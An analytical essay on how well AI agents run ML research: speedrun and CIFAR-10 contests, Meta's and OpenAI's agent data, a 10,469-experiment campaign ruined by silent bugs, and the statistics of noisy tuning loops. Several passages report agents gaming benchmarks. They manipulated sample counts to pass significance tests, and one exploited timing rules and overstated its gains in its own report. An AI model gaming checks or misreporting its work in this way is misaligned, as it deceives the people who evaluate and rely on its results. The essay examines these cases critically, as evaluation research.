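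Four of the 77 records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. In two of them the agent wrote faster GPU code, in one it changed how the GPUs share work and how some of the model's layers connect, and in one it raised the minimum learning rate and began training on shorter texts. Only the last is close to a sweep, and none is a deep idea. But four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and many recent human records are similar. The list also leaves out the agents' failed attempts.

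Station, one of the agents, found that the compiled code had been ignoring the setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months. This finding matters more for routine experiments than Station's record does, because anyone who swept that setting in the meantime would have concluded that it had no effect.

#### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports the largest public test of this kind. It used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a tuned baseline that needs 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needs 2,600. Eighteen models made 153 runs, some of them longer than a week, with eight GPUs each and no internet access. The score is the share of the human lead that an agent's best recipe recovers:

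$$\text{share} = \frac{3290 - s}{3290 - 2600}$$

Here $s$ is the number of steps the recipe needs. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with seeds it couldn't change, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that would occur by chance only about once in a thousand claims. Prime Intellect added these rules because agents in earlier runs had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

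| | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Length of run | Share of human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

Fable 5 made about half of its progress after the first day, so a strong agent can use the extra time. The agents in ResearchGym, which used older models, mostly stopped improving after about nine hours.

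The ranking of the models is less certain than the progress they made. Most models got at least three runs, and only the most promising run of each continued after about a day. At that point, two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart. If the runs follow a bell curve and 54 is the average difference, the best of three is about 40 steps better than a typical run. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 after 24 hours was only 35 steps. Its final lead was much larger, but its run was also three times as long as Opus 5's.

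A baseline that people have already tuned leaves less to gain from simple retuning. The successful changes were mostly to the optimizer, including limits on the size of each update, schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the parameters near the end of training. Some of this is tuning and some is new code, but all of it resembles published work, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect can't tell whether that is a limit of the models or of the speedrun, and the human records are mostly built from existing ideas too.

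Nearly all the models found similar ideas but differed in how well they tested them. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one seed or treated their own crashes as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful form of normalisation because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated close results on three seeds and used eight only when the extra runs were worthwhile.

The instructions also gave a slightly high estimate of the seed noise. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42, the agent then found that repeating a training run with the same seed also changes the result slightly, because GPU arithmetic is not exactly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the difference between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller effects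 without using more compute.

The best agents also ran ablations without being asked. After adding a change, they removed older ones to see whether each still helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new normalisation step had made them useless. When Fable 5 could find no more gains from changing single settings, it tried pairs of changes that each hurt alone but helped together. A plain keep-or-revert loop would have rejected both changes in such a pair.

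These runs also had no AutoML arm for comparison. The human record is a useful reference, but it is the work of many people over a long period. Results also depend heavily on the starting point and the models. Prime Intellect cites another speedrun-based benchmark, by the company Intology, in which agents with about 2.7 days on one machine recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

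#### Real and apparent gains on CIFAR-10

A similar contest is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, as fast as possible on a single GPU. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts without internet access, when the record was 1.98 seconds. Neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 could improve on the record, so both started again from an older recipe that takes 2.59 seconds and measured gains of about 23% over it.

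Most of the gain came from shortening the training schedule. The older recipe started with 10.5 passes through the data, and every run cut this to between 9 and 9.75. The evaluators had lengthened the original schedule because it sometimes fell just short of 94% and agents then wasted time trying to repair it, so the agents were partly undoing that change. Most of the remaining gain came from ordinary hyperparameter tuning.

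Fable 5 found a technique that is common in contests with larger images but that no public CIFAR-10 record had used. It trained the network on images shrunk from 32 by 32 pixels to 24 by 24, moved to 28 by 28 after a few passes, and finished at full size. Smaller images take less time to process, and this saved more time than the slightly longer schedule added. Opus 4.8 had listed the same idea but never tried it, on the mistaken grounds that the fastest recipes already did something similar.

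The test program measured a 22.0% improvement for Fable 5. After people removed the changes that exploited the timing rules and ran the recipe 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%. Fable 5 had moved data preparation to before the clock started, resubmitted its code to try to get a faster machine, and added an untimed 60-second pause to let the GPU cool.

Fable 5 turned to the faster machines and the pause only after it had finished what it considered its real work and an automatic message told it to keep improving. Karpathy's loop also tells the agent never to stop, so an agent that runs out of legitimate ideas there could do the same, though Prasad and colleagues saw no cheating in their few runs of it. A long campaign needs a stopping rule and a timer that the agent can't influence.

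The agent's own summary would not have shown the difference. In the final report of another run, Fable 5 claimed to have cut the time from about 12 seconds to 1.88, but its first measured score was about 2.17, and several of the inventions it listed were already in the recipe it was given.

### Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent

Companies also use agents for long experiments on their own products. These runs cost more, and an agent needs permission to spend. Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent, which the company described in March 2026, works on the models that choose which advertisements people see. One project can last for weeks.

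An engineer and the agent first write a plan. The agent estimates how much GPU time the plan will need, and the engineer approves the budget before anything runs. The work then usually has three phases:

1. Validation tests each idea separately, with many trials in parallel.
2. Combination tests whether promising ideas work better together.
3. Exploitation spends the rest of the budget on the best candidates.

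The combination phase can detect some interactions that one-at-a-time tests miss, but only between ideas that looked promising on their own. It would miss pairs like the ones Fable 5 found, where each change was harmful without the other.

While a model trains, the agent shuts down, and a separate program restarts it when the job ends. This is a sensible way to avoid failures like the one in ResearchGym, where an agent waited eight hours for a run that had crashed. The agent follows a written guide for common faults and drops a trial if it runs out of memory or its loss explodes. It pauses or stops at the budget limit. None of these rules would catch a bug that raises no error.

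Meta reports that the agent "doubled average model accuracy over baseline approaches" on six models. A literal doubling is implausible for mature advertising models, so Meta probably means that the agent improved accuracy twice as much as the usual approach did. Even that claim is hard to assess without knowing the metric or how much computing time each approach used.

The other headline figure is a fivefold increase in engineering output. Three engineers produced proposals for eight models, where Meta would previously have assigned 16 engineers, two per model. The ratio of 5.3 is relative to past practice, not to a similar team working at the same time. Output is also measured in proposals, and an agent that makes proposals easier to produce could raise their number without improving the advertising system.

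### OpenAI's figures on its own researchers

OpenAI has published much broader data, covering the daily work of its whole research organisation. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents did more of every kind of research work between January and August. Growth was especially noticeable in technical help and monitoring training runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, which is useful supporting evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of whether an agent succeeded.

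OpenAI's success rates depend on the judgement of an AI agent, which classified the outcomes of tasks that researchers had delegated and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. The published rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can make a large difference. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the published rate would be 67%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

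The successes in the September data also include tasks where people helped the agent. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If, for example, 70% of such tasks succeeded and people intervened in 55% of those, agents completed about 32% of the tasks on their own. The lower figure is more relevant to an overnight sweep, because nobody is there to intervene.

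OpenAI's November report gives rates for work without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main results:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for these figures, so they don't continue the September series. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learn which tasks agents do well and stop assigning the others, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. The models improved a great deal between March and October, but the table doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

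From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. A sweep needs a lot of monitoring and little or no serving code, so agents' average success rate across all research work probably understates how well they can handle one.

However, 79% may not be the rate at which agents detect faults. If nine out of ten training runs are healthy, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 90% of the time but catches no faults. A better test would count missed faults and false alarms separately. Even then, an AI judge that reads the same logs as the monitoring agent could overlook the same silent bug and record a success.

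#### More agent time and more computing power

In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this measures running time, not research done. It adds up the time of all the agents a researcher runs in parallel, including agents that other agents started, so an agent that spends hours on a failed idea raises the figure as much as one that succeeds. By October the figure had reached 5.7, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

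Counting experiments comes closer to measuring research, but more computing power lets researchers run more experiments with or without an agent. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over that period.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) reports that by November the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, while agent use had grown by about 900% since July. This may be because GPUs, rather than labour, now limit how many experiments researchers can run. Agents may also be preparing each experiment more carefully or doing other work, in which case research could be progressing even though the number of experiments is flat.

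Grendel1209 takes OpenAI's report as evidence against METR's more optimistic assessment of Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. As The Rundown AI notes, that was not a controlled experiment either, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's estimate and OpenAI's count of experiments also measure different things, since better experiments can speed up progress even if researchers don't run more of them.

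Researchers at OpenAI clearly value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. But the question was hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. A company could test the effect directly by randomly choosing half of its projects to run without agents for a few weeks and giving both halves the same number of GPUs.

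## A case study of silent bugs in 10,469 automated experiments

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Xiaoyi Li, 2026) describes the largest of these unattended campaigns, in which two AI agents ran 10,469 experiments in 27 days. It also reports the campaign's faults more openly than the other accounts do. Silent bugs affected about 8,975 of the experiments, or 86%. The system repaired most crashes on its own, but people had to find the silent bugs.

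The task is to tell whether a dashcam video shows a collision. The dataset has 1,500 videos, half of them with a collision or near miss. An existing vision model, called the backbone, turns each frame into a list of numbers. Each trial leaves the backbone unchanged and trains a much smaller network on those numbers. Its encoder relates the frames to one another over time, and a pooling step condenses them into a single summary. The score is average precision (AP), which reaches 1 if the model ranks every collision above every harmless clip.

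Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in parallel. In each cycle, an agent read the 20 best configurations so far, a summary of recent choices and the logs of the last ten failures, then wrote three to five new configurations. An ordinary program ran sweeps around the promising ones, varying the learning rate or the loss settings. Together, the agents and the program produced 42,042 candidates, and the system ran a quarter of them on up to 16 GPUs. The campaign used 3,227 GPU-hours and about $2,000 worth of language-model calls.

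The automatic sweeps made up 7.6% of the experiments but 13% of the top 100. But they started from configurations that already looked good, so this doesn't show that sweeping worked better than the agents' own proposals.

### Four bugs in three days

People fixed the four bugs between 25 and 27 February, roughly 18 days into the campaign.

| Fixed | Bug | Best AP |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Evaluation used the wrong data splits | 0.8478 before the fix |
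| 26 February | The code ignored the loss setting | 0.8851 after the fix |
| 27 February | The code ignored the pooling setting | 0.8962 after the fix |
| 27 February | Evaluation ran differently from training | 0.9245 at the end |

The first bug made the evaluation code load the wrong data splits, which contaminated the test set in 8,730 experiments. If a test set contains training videos, a model gets credit for remembering them. This normally inflates scores and favours configurations that memorise, so the agents may have been misled about which configurations were best as well as how well they scored. The best valid score should be lower after the fix, but Li gives no score between the first and second fixes, and plots a running best, which can't fall.

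The second bug concerned focal loss, a training objective that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, the loss is essentially

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With $\gamma = 3$, the loss is multiplied by 0.001 for a clip with $p = 0.9$ and by 0.125 for one with $p = 0.5$, so training concentrates on the uncertain clip. The configurations specified a loss type and a value of $\gamma$, but the code ignored both. A sweep over $\gamma$ therefore trained the same model repeatedly, and whichever value scored best did so by chance.

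Because of the third bug, the code also ignored the pooling setting. A configuration could specify attention pooling, which learns which frames matter, but the code always used mean pooling, which weights all frames equally. If a crash is visible in two of 20 frames, mean pooling gives those frames 10% of the weight. The search space had 108,000 combinations of discrete options, including three types of loss and four of pooling. Because the code ignored the settings for both, only 9,000 of these combinations were distinct.

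The last bug made evaluation handle padding (the filler that brings clips to equal length) differently from training, so a model could train correctly and still get the wrong score. The best AP rose by 0.028 after the fix, but that gain also includes any other improvements the agents found in the rest of the campaign.

The 8,730 contaminated experiments and the 3,003 that ran after the last fix add up to 11,733, which is more than the paper's total of 10,469. Some counts probably include runs that others leave out, so the 86% figure is approximate.

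### Why the system repaired crashes but missed these bugs

When an experiment crashed, the system passed the error message to a language model, which diagnosed the fault, changed the code and put the experiment back in the queue. The system made 64 repairs this way, and 52 worked at the first attempt. Common repairs included shrinking the batch after a run ran out of memory, handling a missing file and guarding against gradients that were no longer valid numbers. A guard that skips invalid gradients can make a visible failure silent, because the run finishes even if the bug that caused them remains.

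The silent bugs produced no error messages, so nothing triggered a repair. The agents that planned the experiments wrote configurations and read scores, but never checked whether the code did what the configurations specified. Suppose an agent asks for attention pooling, but the code trains with mean pooling and returns a score of 0.84. The leaderboard lists that score under "attention pooling", and both agents treat it as evidence about attention pooling. Running thousands more experiments adds more mislabeled scores without correcting the error.

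Li ran the campaign with Orze, a program Li also develops. Orze requires a training script to return a file with a status and results. The example in its documentation contains an accuracy and a training time, but doesn't record which loss function or pooling method the script actually used.

The agents saw only the 20 best results, where small random differences can easily look like the effect of a setting. Had they seen all the results, an attentive agent might have become suspicious, because a setting with no effect should show no trend over hundreds of runs.

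This blind spot comes from how Li divided the work, not necessarily from the language models. Station, the speedrun agent that found the ignored attention-window setting, worked on the code itself. Li recommends automatic tests that check whether the code follows the configuration, which would not need a language model. The current version of Orze advertises "sealed eval protection". If that means agents can't alter the evaluation code, it prevents one kind of cheating, but it would also have preserved the wrong data splits.

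### What the bugs did to the conclusions

#### Progress that came from repairs

Li describes the progress of the search with a power law, in which the best score after $N$ experiments is

$$\text{AP}^*(N) = a - bN^{-c}$$

Here $a$ is the score the search would eventually reach, $b$ sets the size of the initial gap, and $c$ determines how fast the gap closes. The value of $c$ was 0.34 over the whole campaign but 0.11 for the 3,003 experiments after the last fix. Halving the remaining gap takes $2^{1/c}$ times as many experiments, or about 8 times as many when $c$ is 0.34 and about 550 times as many when it is 0.11. Li concludes that most of the apparent progress came from fixing bugs.

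That is probably right, though the two exponents exaggerate the contrast. The second fit starts on 27 February, when the agents had already found the best backbone and made the easy gains, so progress would have slowed even without bugs. The first curve also fits poorly, because the best score rose in steps when bugs were fixed. Those steps are more direct evidence than the exponents, though a reader who saw only the rising curve could have mistaken them for discoveries by the agents.

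#### How much the architecture mattered

Li's title makes a claim about the dispute over whether agents do more than tune hyperparameters. The evidence is an analysis of variance, which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between architectures, here meaning combinations of backbone and encoder:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

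The numerator measures how far each architecture's average $\bar{y}_g$ is from the overall average $\bar{y}$, weighted by the architecture's number of runs $n_g$. The denominator is the total variation. Li treats the remaining variation as the effect of hyperparameters.

Architecture explained 79% of the variation across the full campaign and 94% across the runs after the fixes. The bugs lowered the first figure because the same architecture scored differently before and after a fix, and the formula counts that difference as variation within an architecture. Anyone who analysed the full data without knowing about the bugs would have attributed 21% of the variation to hyperparameters instead of 6%.

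Separately, the 94% is skewed because the agents ran some architectures far more often than others. When Li drew ten runs from each architecture, architecture's share of the variation fell to 50%. An invented example shows how this can happen. Designs A and B average 0.90 and 0.60 with very consistent scores (standard deviation 0.02), while design C averages 0.75 and varies widely (0.15). With 400 runs each of A and B and 10 of C, architecture explains 97% of the variation. With 10 runs of each, it explains 66%. The fall from 94% to 50% therefore comes from the agents' preferences, not from the bug fixes. The balanced figure better measures how much architecture matters across the designs, and everything else accounts for about half the variation.

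The choice of backbone accounts for most of the effect of architecture. V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video, beat the models trained on still images. Among runs that used it, the encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation. This result holds after the fixes, and the best randomly chosen configurations also used V-JEPA 2. But the agents took about ten days to propose V-JEPA 2. If the list of options had included it from the start, an ordinary sweep with one trial per backbone would have reached it within six trials.

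#### Random search and the two score scales

Li also trained 172 random configurations as a baseline. After 50 trials, random search had reached a best AP of 0.965, compared with 0.985 for the agents. But the agents' 50 trials were the first ones after the last fix, when they could already draw on a leaderboard from thousands of earlier experiments. Random search had no earlier results to use, so the comparison can't show that the agents search more efficiently.

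These scores can't be on the same scale as the campaign's best AP of 0.9245, although Li calls both validation AP. The 0.9245 may come from the test videos, since the system evaluated models on both sets. This matters because models often ranked differently on the two sets, with a rank correlation of only 0.71.

On a second collision dataset, architecture explained 75% of the variation and a different backbone performed best. This adds little evidence about the agents, because the 31 configurations were chosen at random, without an agent.

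Li is the paper's only author and has a commercial interest, because Orze is free but its autonomous agents and automatic repairs require a paid licence. This is a reason for caution about the 52 successful repairs, but the account of the bugs is easier to believe because it makes the product look worse.

### How common silent bugs are

Most surveys find that visible failures are more common than silent ones, at least among the bugs people report. *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) classified 970 bugs from Stack Overflow and GitHub and found that about two thirds caused a crash. *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (Manke, Wardat and colleagues, 2024) cites this study and one other for the claim that more than 60% of bugs are silent, which is nearly the reverse of what the 2019 study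 found.

Software for training on many GPUs shows a similar pattern. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu et al., 2025) examined 308 bugs and found that crashes were the most common symptom, followed by programs that ran normally but gave incorrect results. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan et al., 2025) collected 849 user problems, which were mostly visible ones such as failed installations and memory errors.

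All these surveys undercount silent bugs because someone has to notice a bug before reporting it. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) found 149 relevant faults in 1,059 documents, then another 226 by interviewing 20 researchers and developers. Of their 92 detailed fault categories, 27 came only from the interviews, which gives an idea of how much written reports miss. They also left out ordinary programming errors, which might include a setting that never reaches the code, as in Li's second and third bugs.

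Silent bugs are much more prominent in the compiler of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The compiler rewrites a model to run faster and can change the results by mistake. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 296 problems that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority within a year. In 57 of them, the compiler silently produced wrong outputs, and it caused almost exactly as many crashes. Fast training scripts often use this compiler, so an agent can inherit such a bug without writing any faulty code.

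### Where silent bugs occur

Two surveys cover only silent bugs. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traced 88 errors to their causes. Users' code and the training framework each accounted for 32%, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs* (Hong, Sun and colleagues) studied 365 questions from PyTorch's help forum. It found 53.7% of the bugs in training and execution, 24.7% in the model, 16.2% in the data and 5.4% in the use of GPUs. Their results differ mainly because the first survey relied on bug reports to software libraries, while the second looked at mistakes in users' programs.

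#### Data pipeline

A common mistake in preparing data is to rearrange an array incorrectly. Hong and colleagues describe a program that used `view()` where it needed `permute()`. For a small table, the difference looks like this:

```
x = [[1, 2, 3], [4, 5, 6]]
x.permute(1, 0)   # [[1, 4], [2, 5], [3, 6]]
x.view(3, 2)      # [[1, 2], [3, 4], [5, 6]]
```

Both results have three rows and two columns, so the model accepts either one. But `view()` mixes values from different columns, so the model trains on scrambled data.

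#### Training loop and evaluation

Each training step calculates gradients, which show how to change the parameters, and then applies them. PyTorch adds new gradients to the old ones unless the script clears them first:

```
for batch in data:
    loss = model(batch)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    # missing: optimizer.zero_grad()
```

If the true gradient is always 1, ten steps of a simple optimizer should add up to 10, but with this bug they add up to 55. Hong and colleagues point out that better data may still improve the results, which can convince the developer that the data was the problem. A sweep could similarly hide the bug by finding a lower learning rate that partly compensates for the oversized steps.

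A similar mistake can happen in evaluation. If a script doesn't call `model.eval()` before testing, parts of the model stay in training mode. Batch normalisation, for example, continues to adjust to the data it receives. Li's fourth bug was broadly of this kind.

#### Model

A developer copied a model from Keras, another machine-learning library, to PyTorch and got lower accuracy. The layers were the same, but the two libraries use different random starting values for the embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers. One of the missing lines was:

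```
nn.init.uniform_(self.embedding.weight, -0.05, 0.05)
```

PyTorch draws these values from a far wider range by default. An agent that rebuilds a published baseline in another library can make the same mistake and then report that its new method beats the baseline.

#### Library

Correct user code can also call a faulty function. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, describe a bug in which certain PyTorch functions for managing temporary settings also changed whether the library calculated gradients. In code, the symptom would look roughly like this:

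```
torch.is_grad_enabled()   # False, as the user set it
some_context_function()
torch.is_grad_enabled()   # True
```

Of the 31 previously unknown silent bugs found in PyTorch, 74% had been there for over three years. Comparing results on a CPU and a GPU would have missed 96% of the 31. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) documents another 77 in Keras and TensorFlow.

#### Compiler

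Li and colleagues give an example in which a model should return the next number from a stored list each time it runs:

```
def forward(self):
    self.value += 1
    return self.cache[self.value]
```

Given the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, six calls to the model should return those numbers in order. The compiled model returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler failed to detect that `self.value` had changed and reused an old version of the calculation. A test that runs the model only once would pass. Another compiler bug kept OLMo, an open language model, from training properly.

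#### Distributed training

When many GPUs train one model, some of its layers exist as identical copies on several GPUs, and every copy must receive the same updates. In the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, the optimizer limited the size of gradients for these layers on the first GPU only. In simplified form, the code behaved like this:

```
if gpu == 0:
    clip(gradients)
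update(parameters, gradients)
```

The copies gradually drifted apart, but the loss looked normal. Jiang and colleagues report that the team found the problem after ten days, while investigating a different error. When they reproduced the bug in a small model and merged the diverging copies, the test loss was 2.7% worse after 2,000 steps and 4.7% worse after 4,000. *TTrace* (2025) reports three new bugs of this kind in recent releases of NVIDIA's training libraries, and NVIDIA confirmed all three.

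The software that runs trained models can also have silent bugs. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked normal but scored worse on standard benchmarks. If such an error affected only some configurations in a sweep, the agent would reject good settings because of a software fault.

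## False gains from noisy runs and badly tuned baselines

Correct code can also produce a false gain. An agent that keeps the best of many noisy scores will keep some lucky ones, and a method that gets more tuning than an equally good baseline will usually look better. Simple statistics show how large these errors can be. Human researchers have made both errors for years, and audits of complete agent runs have found similar ones.

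### What extra trials are worth

Suppose that two training methods are equally good, but one gets 50 trials and the other five, and a researcher compares the best score of each. Assume also that the trials are independent and that both methods' scores follow the same bell curve. On average, the best trial then beats a typical one by this many standard deviations:

| Trials | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
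|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the best trial | 0 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 3.04 |

The method with 50 trials looks better by about 1.1 standard deviations (2.25 − 1.16). If val_bpb has a standard deviation of 0.002 across trials, this false lead is 0.0022. For comparison, the hybrid method Centaur led TPE by 0.0017 on Karpathy's script.

The method with more trials also wins 91% of comparisons, because each of the 55 trials is equally likely to be the best and 50 of them belong to that method. This percentage holds for any shape of distribution, but the lead of 1.1 standard deviations assumes a normal distribution. Real searches often include a few terrible configurations, which raise the standard deviation without improving the best trial, so the lead is then smaller than 1.1 standard deviations.

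Rerunning the two winners with new seeds corrects only part of the error. Scores differ between trials because some configurations are better and because of seed noise. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.002 for the configurations and 0.001 for the noise, or 0.0022 combined. The expected gap between the winners is then 0.0024. A fifth of that gap is luck, which new seeds remove. The other 0.0019 is a real difference between the two configurations, so reruns don't remove it, but it comes from the extra tuning, not the method.

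### How a keep-or-revert loop collects lucky changes

A keep-or-revert loop selects on noise one step at a time. Suppose an agent tests 100 changes that have no effect at all. Each run's noise is independent and follows the same distribution, and the loop compares every new score with the best one so far, which it never measures again. The first change beats the baseline with probability 1/2. The second has to beat two earlier scores, which has probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of changes that the loop keeps is

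$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{101} \approx 4.2$$

If the noise follows a bell curve, the log contains about four improvements and a total gain of 2.5 standard deviations, even though the model is only as good as it was at the start. A run of 700 useless changes, the same length as Karpathy's two-day run, would produce about six improvements.

Real improvements cause the loop to keep more useless changes. If a large improvement arrives after 50 of the 100 useless changes, its score replaces the old lucky record, which was harder for a useless change to beat. The loop then keeps about seven useless changes instead of four.

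A best score reached by luck can also make the agent reject real improvements. After 100 useless changes, the best score is typically 2.5 standard deviations better than the script's true average. A change that improves the model by one standard deviation then beats that score only if noise improves its run by at least another 1.5 standard deviations, which happens 7% of the time. The agent would probably discard the change and log the idea as a failure.

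The loop could measure the current best again before each comparison. That removes the barrier, but every useless change then wins half the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) provides a statistical model of such loops. It assumes that the true effects of proposed changes follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and that measurement adds noise with standard deviation $e$. For a single proposed change with a measured gain $\hat\Delta$, the expected true gain is then

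$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(\hat\Delta - \mu)$$

Suppose changes have no effect on average ($\mu = 0$), the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.0005 bits per byte, and seed noise is 0.001 per run. The difference between two runs then has noise of 0.0014. If the measured gain is 0.002, the expected true gain is only 0.0002.

In the paper's setting, much of the noise comes from having few test questions. Only questions on which the old and new versions differ affect the comparison. If two equally good versions differ on 20% of the questions, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points with 64 questions and 2.8 with 256. The model also has an error term shared by all the candidates, because they are all compared with the same current version. One unlucky baseline run can therefore make a whole series of changes look good. If that run scored one standard deviation worse than the script's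 average, a change with no effect would beat it 84% of the time.

Luck can reverse a comparison. If tuning makes a procedure one point worse than the default, but its best score is two points too high, the tuned procedure appears one point better. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests for this error by checking whether the reported gap between a tuned procedure and a fixed default has the same sign as the true gap.

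Agent loops differ in how well they account for noise. The loop in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) runs one experiment at a time so that each hypothesis gets an "unambiguous" outcome. This links each score to a particular change, but a single run can't show whether the change or the random seed was responsible. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) treats the loop's winner as a candidate until a separate audit reruns it with new seeds.

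### Weak baselines in human research

Unequal tuning was common long before agents ran experiments. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an example from metric learning, in which a model learns to place similar images close together. Over several years, published accuracy rose steadily above that of the original method, contrastive loss. When researchers tuned old and new methods equally well, nearly all performed the same. The apparent gains had been measured against the average baseline accuracy reported in papers, and most of those numbers came from people promoting a newer method.

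*Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) reports that, in image classification with little training data, tuning the standard baseline beat its published results by large margins. The paper's results for newer methods were much closer to the published ones, apparently because the inventors of those methods had tuned them well but left the baseline at default settings that suit large datasets. The studies used different samples of the data, so the comparison is approximate, but that would not explain why only the baseline improved so much.

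Researchers can end up with a weak baseline without being dishonest. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) points out that they may pick a learning-rate schedule that suits their new method without knowing whether it suits the baseline. An agent that edits a training script makes many such choices in one night and keeps the ones that suit the current version of the script.

#### Optimizers for language models

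The most detailed numbers come from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which compares AdamW, the standard optimizer for training language models, with ten alternatives, most of which were claimed to be 1.4 to 2 times faster. The paper defines speedup as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and the alternative needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

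Many earlier papers took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer no better than tuned AdamW could therefore have shown a twofold speedup over this baseline.

Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer the same way to make the comparison fair. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, then tuned only the most sensitive hyperparameters for larger runs. In one example, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263, more than ten times the threshold.

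After tuning, the claimed speedups shrank:

| | Claimed speedup | Speedup over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Mars | 2× | below 1.2× on average for optimizers of its type |
| Sophia | 2× | no significant speedup below 0.5 billion parameters |

The best alternatives are still faster than AdamW, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast. Model size accounts for part of the drop in speedup, because the advantage fades as models grow. At 1.2 billion parameters, the faster optimizers did not improve results on standard language tests, where AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon averaged 66.98.

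Soap's claim was the closest to the measured result, and its inventors were among the few who had run a separate sweep for the baseline. Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower. Tuning a baseline carefully can therefore still fail if a fault elsewhere in the code changes the best settings.

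Using identical settings for every optimizer is also unfair. Weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero, works best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer but at about 0.1 for AdamW, so a benchmark that fixed it at 0.1 for both would handicap Lion. The margins between optimizers are also small enough that one bad setting can reverse a ranking. In one experiment, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over Mars.

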